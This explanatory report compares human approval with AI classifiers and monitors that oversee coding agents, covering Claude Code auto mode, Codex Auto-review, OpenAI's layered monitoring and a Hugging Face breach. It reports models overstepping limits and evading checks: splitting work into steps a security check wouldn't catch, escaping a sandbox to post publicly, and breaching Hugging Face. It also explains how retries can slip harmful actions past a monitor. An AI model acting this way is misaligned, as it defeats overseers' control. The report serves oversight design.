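People become less vigilant the longer they monitor something. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more of these after the first half hour. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that such experiments use brief signals, while a screening image stays on the display until the reader moves on. A permission prompt also stays on the screen, so the person receiving it won't miss it by looking away, but they can still click without reading it.

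People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Professionals have the same difficulty. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

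*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could tell them from harmless objects about as well as when targets were common, but they needed more evidence before reporting one. Suppose a reviewer rates commands from 0 to 10 for suspicion and at first rejects everything above 5. After a hundred harmless commands, the reviewer might reject only those above 8. Expertise did not reliably protect against this shift. The average shift may be an overestimate, because small studies tended to report larger ones. Few studies tested targets rarer than 1%.

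This makes simple appeals to concentrate look unpromising. The reviewer hasn't become blind to danger but has learned, correctly, that almost everything is harmless.

The third effect is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

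| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The system was simulated, and the result can't be applied directly to daily practice. Doctors don't always defer this much. *Black Box Warning* mentions a study in which clinicians accepted a wrong automated reading of a heart trace in a quarter of cases. Participants in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, but the paper contrasts them with 223 dermatologists in another study who relied little on AI advice.

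According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a machine's error when the machine is usually reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. The Patriot crews of 2003 were in a similar position.

If nearly all of a monitor's flags are right, automation bias will tend to make the reviewer confirm the wrong ones too, so asking adds a delay and saves few harmless actions from being blocked. When correct flags are rare, the reviewer learns to dismiss flags in general, including the few that matter. The fall from 17% to 5% in the results from Anthropic's testers resembles this second case, but rarity, boredom or habit could each have caused it.

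### Overridden and unread alerts

Hospitals have long used soft limits, such as prescribing software that may warn a doctor of an allergy, a high dose or a clash with another drug. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts.

Pharmacists and doctors who reviewed those overrides afterwards judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study. Overrides of allergy warnings were judged appropriate most often, and overrides of warnings about kidney function much less often. A doctor can also override a warning and still act on it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* notes that the doctor may order a follow-up heart trace because of the warning.

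*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in primary care, after the clinics had screened out many unimportant ones. Doctors and other prescribers accepted 40% of the alerts. The researchers then reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68% of them appropriate. If that share holds for all overrides and all the accepted alerts were right, about 59% of the alerts deserved action and prescribers acted on roughly two thirds of those. That is about five times the detection rate in Anthropic's experiment, but the alerts in this study were also right far more often.

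Computer security teams leave many alerts uninvestigated. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports a Ponemon Institute survey in which the average organisation had 4,330 alerts a day, seven people to handle them, and investigated 37%. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) puts the uninvestigated share lower, at 28%, based on a survey of 250 professionals, 60% of whom said an uninvestigated alert had later become a serious incident. Companies that sell automated alert handling paid for both surveys, so they had an interest in alarming results.

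Even the investigated alerts can't have received much attention. In the Ponemon survey, 37% of the 4,330 daily alerts were investigated, which is about 1,600 a day, or 229 for each of the seven people. Each person would have about two minutes per alert in an eight-hour day with no breaks. *SherAgent* (2026) found that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes for one high-severity alert, and respondents to Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026) said a thorough investigation takes 75 minutes on average. Either software does much of the investigating, or people often only glance at the alerts they count as investigated.

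### What improves review

**Fewer and better-chosen alerts** give reviewers more time and make each alert more believable. The primary care study is consistent with this, but no group in it saw the unscreened alerts, so it can't show how much the screening helped. Yan tested filtering directly by having a language model let eight harmless actions through and refer the other ten, seven of them out of bounds, to one group of participants. This group blocked 53.9% of the out-of-bounds actions, no better than the 59.6% among people who saw all 18 prompts. A session of 18 prompts may be too short to tire anyone, so the benefit could still appear over a working day.

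It also matters which cases go to the reviewer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 29.6% of its cases and the other 39.2%.

**Evidence shown with the alert** can let a person answer a question they otherwise couldn't. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a common command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. In one project, it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate. In another, exactly the same command deletes the source code because the settings file is different.

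Their system runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and reports what it changed, read or tried to send. With this report, the approver let through harm in 7.8% of tasks where a tool hid something destructive, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. It blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions. Observing a command's effects reduced both harm and false blocks, while predicting them reduced only harm. The approver was a language model, but a person who sees only a command's text faces the same ambiguity. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line changes to code were also less likely to approve destructive commands.

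The evidence also has to be short enough to read, unlike the 711 warnings that Citigroup's trader dismissed.

**Planted test cases** make harmful actions seem less rare. Airports already project fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage and tell the screener afterwards. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested the idea with students who looked for a letter T among shapes like an L. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. The students found more of the Ts in these displays when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all had a T and showed the students where it was.

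But when students had to look for both Ts and Os and all the planted targets were Ts, they got no better at finding Os. So a company that plants only file deletions shouldn't expect its reviewers to get better at noticing stolen passwords.

Caruso and colleagues found that telling people the result after every search increased the effect of rarity, probably because they kept hearing that there was nothing to find. Feedback on planted cases instead tells people that there was something to find. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases didn't improve detection over having two people read each image.

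Planted cases are also the most direct way to measure m. If a team plants 100 harmful commands over a month and the reviewers catch half, the true rate is probably between 40% and 60%. At three minutes each, the 100 commands take five hours to review.

**Time to investigate** helps if people use it to look for evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 programmers tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed the visible checks. They fixed 28 of 71 such faults. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they failed, though some of the difference may be time spent on the repair itself.

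Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the fault, so high confidence was not a reliable sign that they had found it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants caught half of the hidden faults that came right after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but if the pattern holds, test cases planted to keep reviewers alert would have to be frequent.

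Forcing people to wait does little. Becker and colleagues list it among the remedies that failed to remove the effect of rarity in visual search, along with filming participants and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at.

### What people can still add

The strongest argument for asking a person is that they may know something the monitor doesn't. In the review by Poly and colleagues, doctors gave reasons for overriding alerts such as that the patient had taken the drug combination before without trouble, the medication list was out of date, or the doctor already planned to monitor the risk. Similarly, the user who asked for old branches to be cleaned up knows which ones they meant. This argument supports asking that user, but it is much weaker for a reviewer elsewhere who sees the same text as the monitor.

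People can also answer for a decision. A named engineer who approves a change to a payment system can explain the reasons, accept the consequences and correct the rule that let a mistake through. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* lists emphasizing human accountability as one possible way to prevent automation bias. But someone who has two minutes per alert is responsible for decisions they have little real control over. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, presumably because there are fewer of these decisions and each has more at stake.

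A person might notice something odd about a case unlike anything in the classifier's training data. This argument for asking a human is plausible but has less evidence behind it. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Like Citigroup's trader, people seem better at noticing strange consequences than strange requests.

A reviewer who sees only flagged actions can't find what the monitor misses. RTInsights' *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching* (2026), an opinion piece by a consultant, recommends regularly checking a sample of the cases the system cleared. A purely random sample would find very little. In the earlier example of a million actions, the monitor misses about 17 harmful ones among the 996,000 it doesn't flag, so a reviewer who checked 1,000 of those at random would have less than a 2% chance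 of seeing one. It would make more sense to check actions that almost triggered a flag or involved a tool the monitor had rarely seen.

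## How do monitors block single actions by AI agents?

A coding agent can submit a command to a second language model, called a classifier, instead of asking a person to approve it. Anthropic introduced this in Claude Code in March 2026 as auto mode. New interactive sessions now start in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

### One command through auto mode

Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up old branches. The agent reads the project's notes on branch names, saves a list of old branches in a file, and then issues the command to delete those branches from the shared server.

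Reading the notes needs no check, because file reading belongs to a fixed set of tools that can't change anything. Saving the list also skips the classifier, because it is an edit inside the project folder. The classifier does check the deletion, along with web requests, changes to files outside the project and any attempt to start a helper agent.

Users can write rules that let other commands skip the classifier. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these, such as a rule allowing any Python program, because they would exempt the commands that can do the most damage. Narrower rules still apply, and Anthropic warns that they can let through a destructive option the rule's author didn't foresee.

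The exemption for edits leaves many actions unchecked. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode, which used 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were file edits that never reached the classifier, according to besthub.dev's summary of the results, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* An agent can often get the same result by editing a file as by running a command.

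The deletion first goes through a fast filter. A classifier instructed to err on the side of blocking reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, then answers yes or no without reasoning. If it finds nothing wrong, the command runs immediately. Otherwise, the classifier rereads the same text, this time instructed to reason before deciding.

In this slower stage, the classifier compares the command with more than twenty block rules, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for. Deleting the branches could cause an irreversible loss, and "clean up old branches" is too vague to count as permission. Under Anthropic's rules, anything the agent chooses by itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so the classifier blocks the command.

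The agent receives the reason for the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to bypass the block. It could show the user the list of branches and ask whether to delete them. If the user replies "delete these 14 branches from the shared server", the classifier can allow the command, because a specific request overrides most block rules. "Yes" alone probably wouldn't be enough, because the classifier doesn't receive the agent's question.

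### Why the classifier doesn't read explanations

An agent about to delete branches might write that the user had already approved this, or that it had created all the branches itself. A classifier that read this explanation could allow the deletion even if the explanation was wrong. Anthropic therefore removes everything the agent writes except its commands from the classifier's input.

It also removes the output of those commands, because a web page or file may contain instructions planted by an attacker. The agent still needs to read this output, so a separate program scans it first and adds a warning if the output looks like an attempt to take over the agent.

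Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. When the classifier also read the agent's text and the command outputs, it got worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes further than the user would allow. When it read only the commands, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

Removing the outputs also removes useful facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 4127, a checker that sees only the command can't tell whose job that is. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, measured the effect with nine language models as checkers. When the request stated which jobs the agent could cancel, checkers that saw only the commands still approved 60% of the forbidden cancellations, while those that also saw the outputs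 approved 4%. But when the request didn't state the limits, adding outputs didn't reduce misses across the whole set of actions, which fits Anthropic's result.

Anthropic now gives the classifier a few facts about the situation, such as whether code is about to go to a public site or whether a command would discard unsaved changes. It still withholds the agent's own account. Anthropic says this added context was the main reason the share of missed attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Apollo Research's tests. Among the attacks Anthropic never saw, however, the new version missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Apollo designed its attacks to defeat the classifier, so the 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

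### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic published three tests of auto mode in March 2026.

| | Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions | Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real ones | Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 synthetic ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Of the 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' own sessions, the fast filter alone would have wrongly stopped about 850. The reasoning stage released all but about 40 of those, but it also released 39 of the synthetic leaks that the filter had caught.

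Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much damage a wrong block does. Suppose again that one action in 10,000 is harmful. In a million actions, the reasoning stage prevents about 81,000 wrong blocks and lets through about 10 more harmful actions, or one for every 7,800 wrong blocks it prevents. In the first worked case, a harmful action did 10,000 times as much damage as a wrong block, so using the fast filter alone would do slightly less damage overall. But a wrong block would probably do more damage than that case assumes if the filter blocked one harmless action in twelve, because the agent would spend much of its time on detours and many users would switch the monitor off.

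The classifier missed nine of 52 actions, or 17%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%, so the sample is good evidence that the classifier catches most overeager actions of this kind, but it is too small to distinguish a miss rate of 10% from one of 25%. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed. The interval doesn't account for that exclusion.

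The interval is only about 4% to 7% for the 1,000 synthetic leaks. Anthropic generated these leaks for the test, many of them disguised, and real leaks may be easier or harder to spot.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), and the agent might overwrite the branch's history. The request is related to that action but doesn't mention overwriting anything. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it tried did more harm than good.

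### Requests that leave out the limits

Yang and colleagues ran three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, on the 128 tasks that Ji and colleagues had used. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a set of experiments. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't say so. The three agents' checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that the answer key didn't permit.

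Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, and submitted the same actions again with and without it.

| | Forbidden actions approved, original request | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
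| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The 67% and Anthropic's 17% are compatible because the classifier had a different task in each test. Of the 143 forbidden actions in the experiment, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier output, so a careful person reading the same text couldn't have known about it either. The user could have known, which is a reason to ask the user when a request is vague.

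Claude Code's own agent produced only 24 of the forbidden actions, so its percentages are rough. Its checker was also inconsistent, approving 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three separate passes.

Stating the limits also changed what the agents did. When Yang and colleagues repeated all the tasks with the extra sentence, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. However, the sentences came from the answer key, so the limits they stated were complete and correct. A real user would have to think of the limits beforehand, and the experiment didn't test what happens when the user forgets one.

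A stronger model is not necessarily a better checker. Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checker with Claude Opus 5.5, and the number of missed actions fell from 10 to 1 out of 24. But the new model refused to answer every request that reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict, so the lower miss rate reflected a malfunction rather than better checking. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134.

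### What happens after a block

Anthropic calls its approach deny-and-continue. Because a wrong block usually costs only one retry, the monitor can afford to act without asking anyone.

The same approach gives an agent more than one chance to get a harmful action past the classifier. Suppose an agent keeps looking for new ways to delete the branches, and the classifier has a 17% chance of missing each attempt, independently of the others. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 43% after three tries and 84% after ten. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that has blocked one version of a command is likely to block a similar one. But the varying verdicts on the same 24 actions show that repetition can still help a harmful action get through.

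Claude Code therefore stops the agent after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session and goes back to asking the user for approval. If the agent is running unattended and can't ask anyone, Claude Code ends the run.

With a false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent would get twenty wrong blocks in about 5,000 checked actions on average, and three in a row would almost never happen if the errors were independent. But wrong blocks cluster. If an agent needs a company server that the classifier isn't configured to trust, the classifier may block every attempt to reach it.

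*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 pm and found three finished code changes in the morning. If three wrong blocks ended an unattended run like that at 11 pm, most of the night's work would not get done. A company can make this less likely by listing its trusted servers and storage in the settings before the run starts.

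After a wrong block, a user who is present can open a list of recent denials and mark the action for retry, or state the intended action in a new message. This works for most block rules but not for hard denies, such as the rule against sending secrets outside the company. An organisation can add its own hard denies.

Even a hard deny depends on the classifier's judgement, because it is a rule in ordinary language. The classifier can't block a leak that it doesn't recognise as one. Deny rules match the text of a command, so they don't depend on a model's judgement, but they can miss a command written in a form that their author didn't expect. If an action must never happen, a company is better off using both and also withholding the password or access that the action requires.

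### Harm in real sessions

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from May and June 2026, 2.4% of auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of manual sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't requested. A language model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a severity of 7 or more, with 7 being damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

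Users chose their own mode, and some pick manual approval for riskier work. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at Gusto, a payroll software company, who leaves auto mode and checks each command himself when he works on production infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even when both kinds of approval work equally well.

The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and ten in each contained serious harm. If the systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the percentages of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. The percentages could also make auto mode look less safe than it is, because its agents work about nine times as long between interruptions, which may give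 them more opportunities to do harm in a single session.

A better comparison would assign sessions to modes at random. If that isn't possible, Anthropic could compare plans, because auto mode became the default for individual and team plans in August, while companies on enterprise plans still had to opt in. If serious harm decreased on individual and team plans but not on enterprise plans, the classifier would be a more likely explanation than users' choice of work for each mode.

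Companies' own counts are harder to interpret. About 10% of sessions at Gusto included a block, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless checked actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block, so we can't tell from the count how many of Gusto's blocks stopped anything harmful.

### Codex and Android Studio

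Codex has an optional automated reviewer, which OpenAI calls Auto-review. OpenAI's documentation lists the user as the default reviewer. The two products differ in what they check and in what the reviewer can see.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions checked | Most commands, web requests and edits outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| Agent's messages to the user | Hidden from the reviewer | Visible |
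| Command outputs | Hidden, apart from selected facts | Visible |
| Limit on blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| At the limit | Asks the user, or ends an unattended run | Ends the agent's current turn |

Codex's reviewer can also look up missing information, as long as it doesn't change anything. It should therefore be better at working out whose job the agent is about to cancel, but it is also more exposed to a persuasive agent or planted instructions. OpenAI notes that the reviewer rarely looks anything up. Neither company shows its reviewer the agent's private reasoning.

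Codex and Claude Code also differ in how many blocks they allow before stopping an agent. An agent that Codex blocks on every sixth review never reaches ten blocks in 50 reviews, so it can continue indefinitely. Claude Code would stop the same agent after 120 checked actions. Codex's limit is therefore less likely to end a long session because of occasional wrong blocks.

Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved and caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. These figures don't show whether it performs better than Anthropic's auto mode, because Anthropic used 52 overeager actions from real sessions.

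Some of Codex's approvals in the experiment by Yang and colleagues reflect a different policy. Codex's reviewer, Auto-review, rates both the user's authorisation and the risk of an action. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 forbidden actions as low in authorisation and medium in risk, then approved 16 of them. In almost every case, it noted that the damage would be small or reversible. OpenAI designed Auto-review to stop serious or lasting harm, so it may be following its instructions when it lets an agent delete a colleague's replaceable file, even though the colleague might object.

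Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, to compare the two products' resistance to planted instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. Without a reviewer, the rates were 0.09% for recent Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test is therefore better evidence that Auto-review helps than that auto mode does, because auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

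The agent in Android Studio, Google's program for writing Android apps, uses something closer to manual approval. According to Google's *Manage agent permissions*, the agent asks before taking a type of action the user hasn't yet approved, and the user can allow it once or always. A broad permission, such as writing files, also covers related tools. Common commands that only read files run without a prompt if the agent already has access. In a system like this, one click on "Always allow" can remove the person from many later decisions without putting another reviewer in their place.

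### Changes that people should still review

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it called the feature "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure changes, and conceded that auto mode was arguably a step back for anyone who actually checked every action. Anthropic still recommends reviewing these high-stakes changes by hand, although its hired testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did.

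The advice is compatible with that result because the value of a review depends on what is at stake. Suppose one production change in 200 is harmful, the classifier misses 17% of those, and each one that gets through costs $1 million, so the expected loss per change is $850. An engineer who spends ten minutes on each change and catches half of what the classifier missed saves $425 per change on average, for perhaps $10 of work. If an ordinary command has a one in 10,000 chance of doing $10,000 of damage, the expected loss with the same classifier is 17 cents, which is less than the cost of having an engineer read the command.

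Users can add this kind of review without leaving auto mode. In Claude Code, an "ask" rule holds any matching command until the user approves it, whatever the classifier decides. A platform manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told Vorwerck that he had configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages because he didn't want the agent to contact people on his behalf. Like deny rules, ask rules can miss variants of a command. A rule for commands beginning with "git push", which sends code to a shared server, doesn't catch the same command with an option between the two words. For a more reliable check, Anthropic recommends a small program that inspects the full text of each command before it runs.

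## When should an AI monitor pause a whole run and page a person?

A classifier like the one in auto mode checks each command as it arrives, which works well when a single command does the damage. An agent that works for days can also cause harm through a series of commands that each look ordinary. To catch this, a monitor has to review the whole run, and by the time it detects the pattern, there may be no single command left to block. It can still pause the run and page a person on duty with an urgent alert.

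### Steps that look acceptable one at a time

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work on hard problems for very long periods. While working on a problem to which other AI systems had already submitted private solutions, the model tried to get those solutions. When a security check blocked its first attempt, it rearranged the work into steps that the check wouldn't catch, and explained why in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. A reviewer would have had little reason to object to one of those steps alone, but would have immediately understood what the model was doing after reading the whole run.

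Weak signs of harm can add up quickly. Suppose one run in 10,000 is harmful, and a certain kind of odd step is twice as likely in a harmful run as in a harmless one. After one such step, the chance that the run is harmful is 0.02%, usually far too low to justify a block. After ten, it is about 9%, and after 14, about 62%. A monitor that judges each action on its own never puts the chance above 0.02%. This calculation treats the steps as independent evidence, which they rarely are. An agent with a broken tool may do the same odd thing ten times for one harmless reason, so a monitor should give less weight to repeated signs.

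Reviewing actions one at a time still catches a lot. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI replayed runs from the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face (covered below) and found that Codex's Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. But a persistent agent may respond to a denial by looking for a way around it. The limits on repeated blocks in Claude Code and Codex are a crude form of whole-run review, because they only count refusals and ignore what the agent was trying to do.

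A monitor needs stronger evidence to pause a run than to block a command. At auto mode's false positive rate of 0.4%, a run with 1,000 harmless checked actions has a 98% chance of at least one wrong flag, if the errors are independent. If every flag paused the run, almost no long task would finish without an interruption, and a wrong pause is usually far more disruptive than a wrong block, which leads to a single retry.

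### Letting the user resume the session

After incidents like the one with the private solutions, OpenAI suspended internal access to the model and added a monitor that reviews each run as it happens. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit set by the user, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user can then examine what happened and let the model continue if the alarm was false.

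As with plans, users will probably find a whole session easier to judge than a single command. But if false pauses are common, users will probably learn to resume runs without checking them, just as many approve permission prompts without reading them. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

OpenAI tested the monitor by rerunning a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the misses as low in severity. One miss was a command to stop every program the model had permission to stop. The command timed out before it took effect, so the low rating reflects what happened, not what the command could have done. The reruns are also a rough test, because the set was small and the model doesn't misbehave in the same way each time.

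Another episode shows the value of pausing early. The model's instructions allowed it to post the results of a public programming contest only on Slack, the company's messaging service. It spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then posted them on a public website. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the model's method, and six later record-setting entries mentioned the post. A whole-run monitor would have had about an hour to detect the escape attempt, while an alert triggered by the post would have come too late to keep the method private.

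### OpenAI's layered monitor

OpenAI uses a larger system to monitor its own training runs and tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how it worked in August. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to a series of automated investigators, each more thorough and more expensive to run than the last. The investigators examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. In October, OpenAI listed five layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

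OpenAI estimated that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, although this varies a lot between types of work. An invented example shows how layers keep that share down. Suppose the detectors use 1% as much computing as a session, the reviewer uses half as much as the session, and a full investigation uses five times as much. If the detectors check every session, the reviewer reads 20% of them and the investigators examine 1%, the total is 1% + 10% + 5%, or 16% of the computing being monitored, compared with 500% for investigating every session.

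The saving comes with a higher risk of missing harmful sessions, because later layers check only what earlier ones pass on. If three layers catch 95%, 90% and 95% of the harmful sessions that reach them, the chain catches about 81%. The first detector should therefore have a low threshold for flagging, since a later layer can correct a false positive but not a false negative.

Unlike Claude Code's classifier, OpenAI's monitor reads the model's reasoning. The reasoning can reveal a plan before the model carries it out, as it did with the private solutions. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told the magazine that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. The monitor also checks actions,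 so it doesn't depend on the reasoning alone.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found gaps in the system as it stood on 21 July, before the August changes.

### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor identifying concerning activity. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Staff then have another 30 minutes to investigate. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show that the alert is false.

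Under OpenAI's rule, a run stops when the evidence is unclear. If staff needed proof of harm first, the run would continue while they looked for it. The rule suits these investigations because half an hour is often too short to work out what an agent was doing.

If both steps take their full 30 minutes, the agent can keep acting for an hour between detection and the pause. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 360 actions in that time. The hour starts at detection, which may come well after the harmful activity began.

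The monitor for training runs and tests does not pause anything itself under this procedure, so the run continues if nobody answers the page. In its August technical report on the breach, OpenAI said it was building a way to end tests automatically if staff didn't respond within a short time.

| OpenAI monitor | What happens automatically | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Session monitor for the long-running model | Pauses the session and alerts the user | Decide whether to resume |
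| Monitor for training runs and tests | Detects, investigates and pages staff | Pause the run |
| Planned addition for tests | Ends the test if nobody responds | Respond in time to prevent this |
| Monitor for outside developers | Stops some conversations | Check the work and start again |

The pause in training runs and tests is at about level 4 on the ten-level scale, and the planned addition would move it to level 6 for tests.

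The cost model can show when a monitor should pause a run before anyone investigates. Suppose a half-hour pause wastes $1,500 of computing in a test, a harmful run would do $100,000 of damage in that half hour, and staff recognise 90% of harmful runs. Pausing is cheaper if the chance of harm is above 1,500 / (1,500 + 90,000), or 1.6%, which is about one alert in 60. For a large training run that wastes $15,000 in half an hour, the threshold is 14%, or one alert in seven. With these figures, a company could reasonably pause tests automatically and let staff investigate for half an hour before they stop a large training run.

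### A version for outside developers

OpenAI also monitors agents that other companies build with its models. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, this monitor reviews reasoning and actions asynchronously, looking for agents that misinterpret their instructions when they handle sensitive data or make destructive changes. It can stop a conversation but cannot undo actions the agent has already completed.

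Stopping a run is safest when the task can be left half done. Suppose an agent is moving 60 customer accounts to a new database, deleting each old copy as it goes, and the monitor stops it after the fortieth account. If the agent was making a mistake, the stop saves the last 20 accounts, but someone has to repair the first 40. If the alarm was false, the company's customers are now split across two databases, which could cause more trouble than letting the agent finish.

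OpenAI offers no general way to resume a stopped conversation. Developers are supposed to prevent further actions, keep their records, and ask the user or operator to compare the agent's work with the intended task. They shouldn't retry the blocked work automatically. A false alarm therefore disrupts work more here than under the internal session monitor, where the user can let the model continue. But a hurried user also can't dismiss the warning with one click.

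Whether the monitor can stop a conversation depends on how the developer's software connects to OpenAI. If the monitor can link later requests to the same conversation, it can block them. For some other requests, it can only send an alert, and only to developers who have set up a way to receive it. The monitor doesn't cover OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, although other safety checks still apply there.

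The alert gives the developer at most a general category of concern, without a transcript or a full report, so the developer has to reconstruct events from their own logs. A "request_paused" value of "true" confirms only that OpenAI has registered a block, so the developer still has to check whether the agent's work has stopped. OpenAI recommends keeping human approval for consequential actions.

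### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Agents taking the test escaped their isolated environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations, while looking for help with their tasks. OpenAI had not intended this.

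The monitor that reads models' reasoning wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI had concentrated it on internal coding agents and its most advanced training runs. More conventional security tools were running and raised several alerts.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool reports suspicious activity, and on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | A second alert leads staff to take a compromised server offline |
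| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July, 00.06 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11 July, 04.38 | Agents obtain internal information from Hugging Face |
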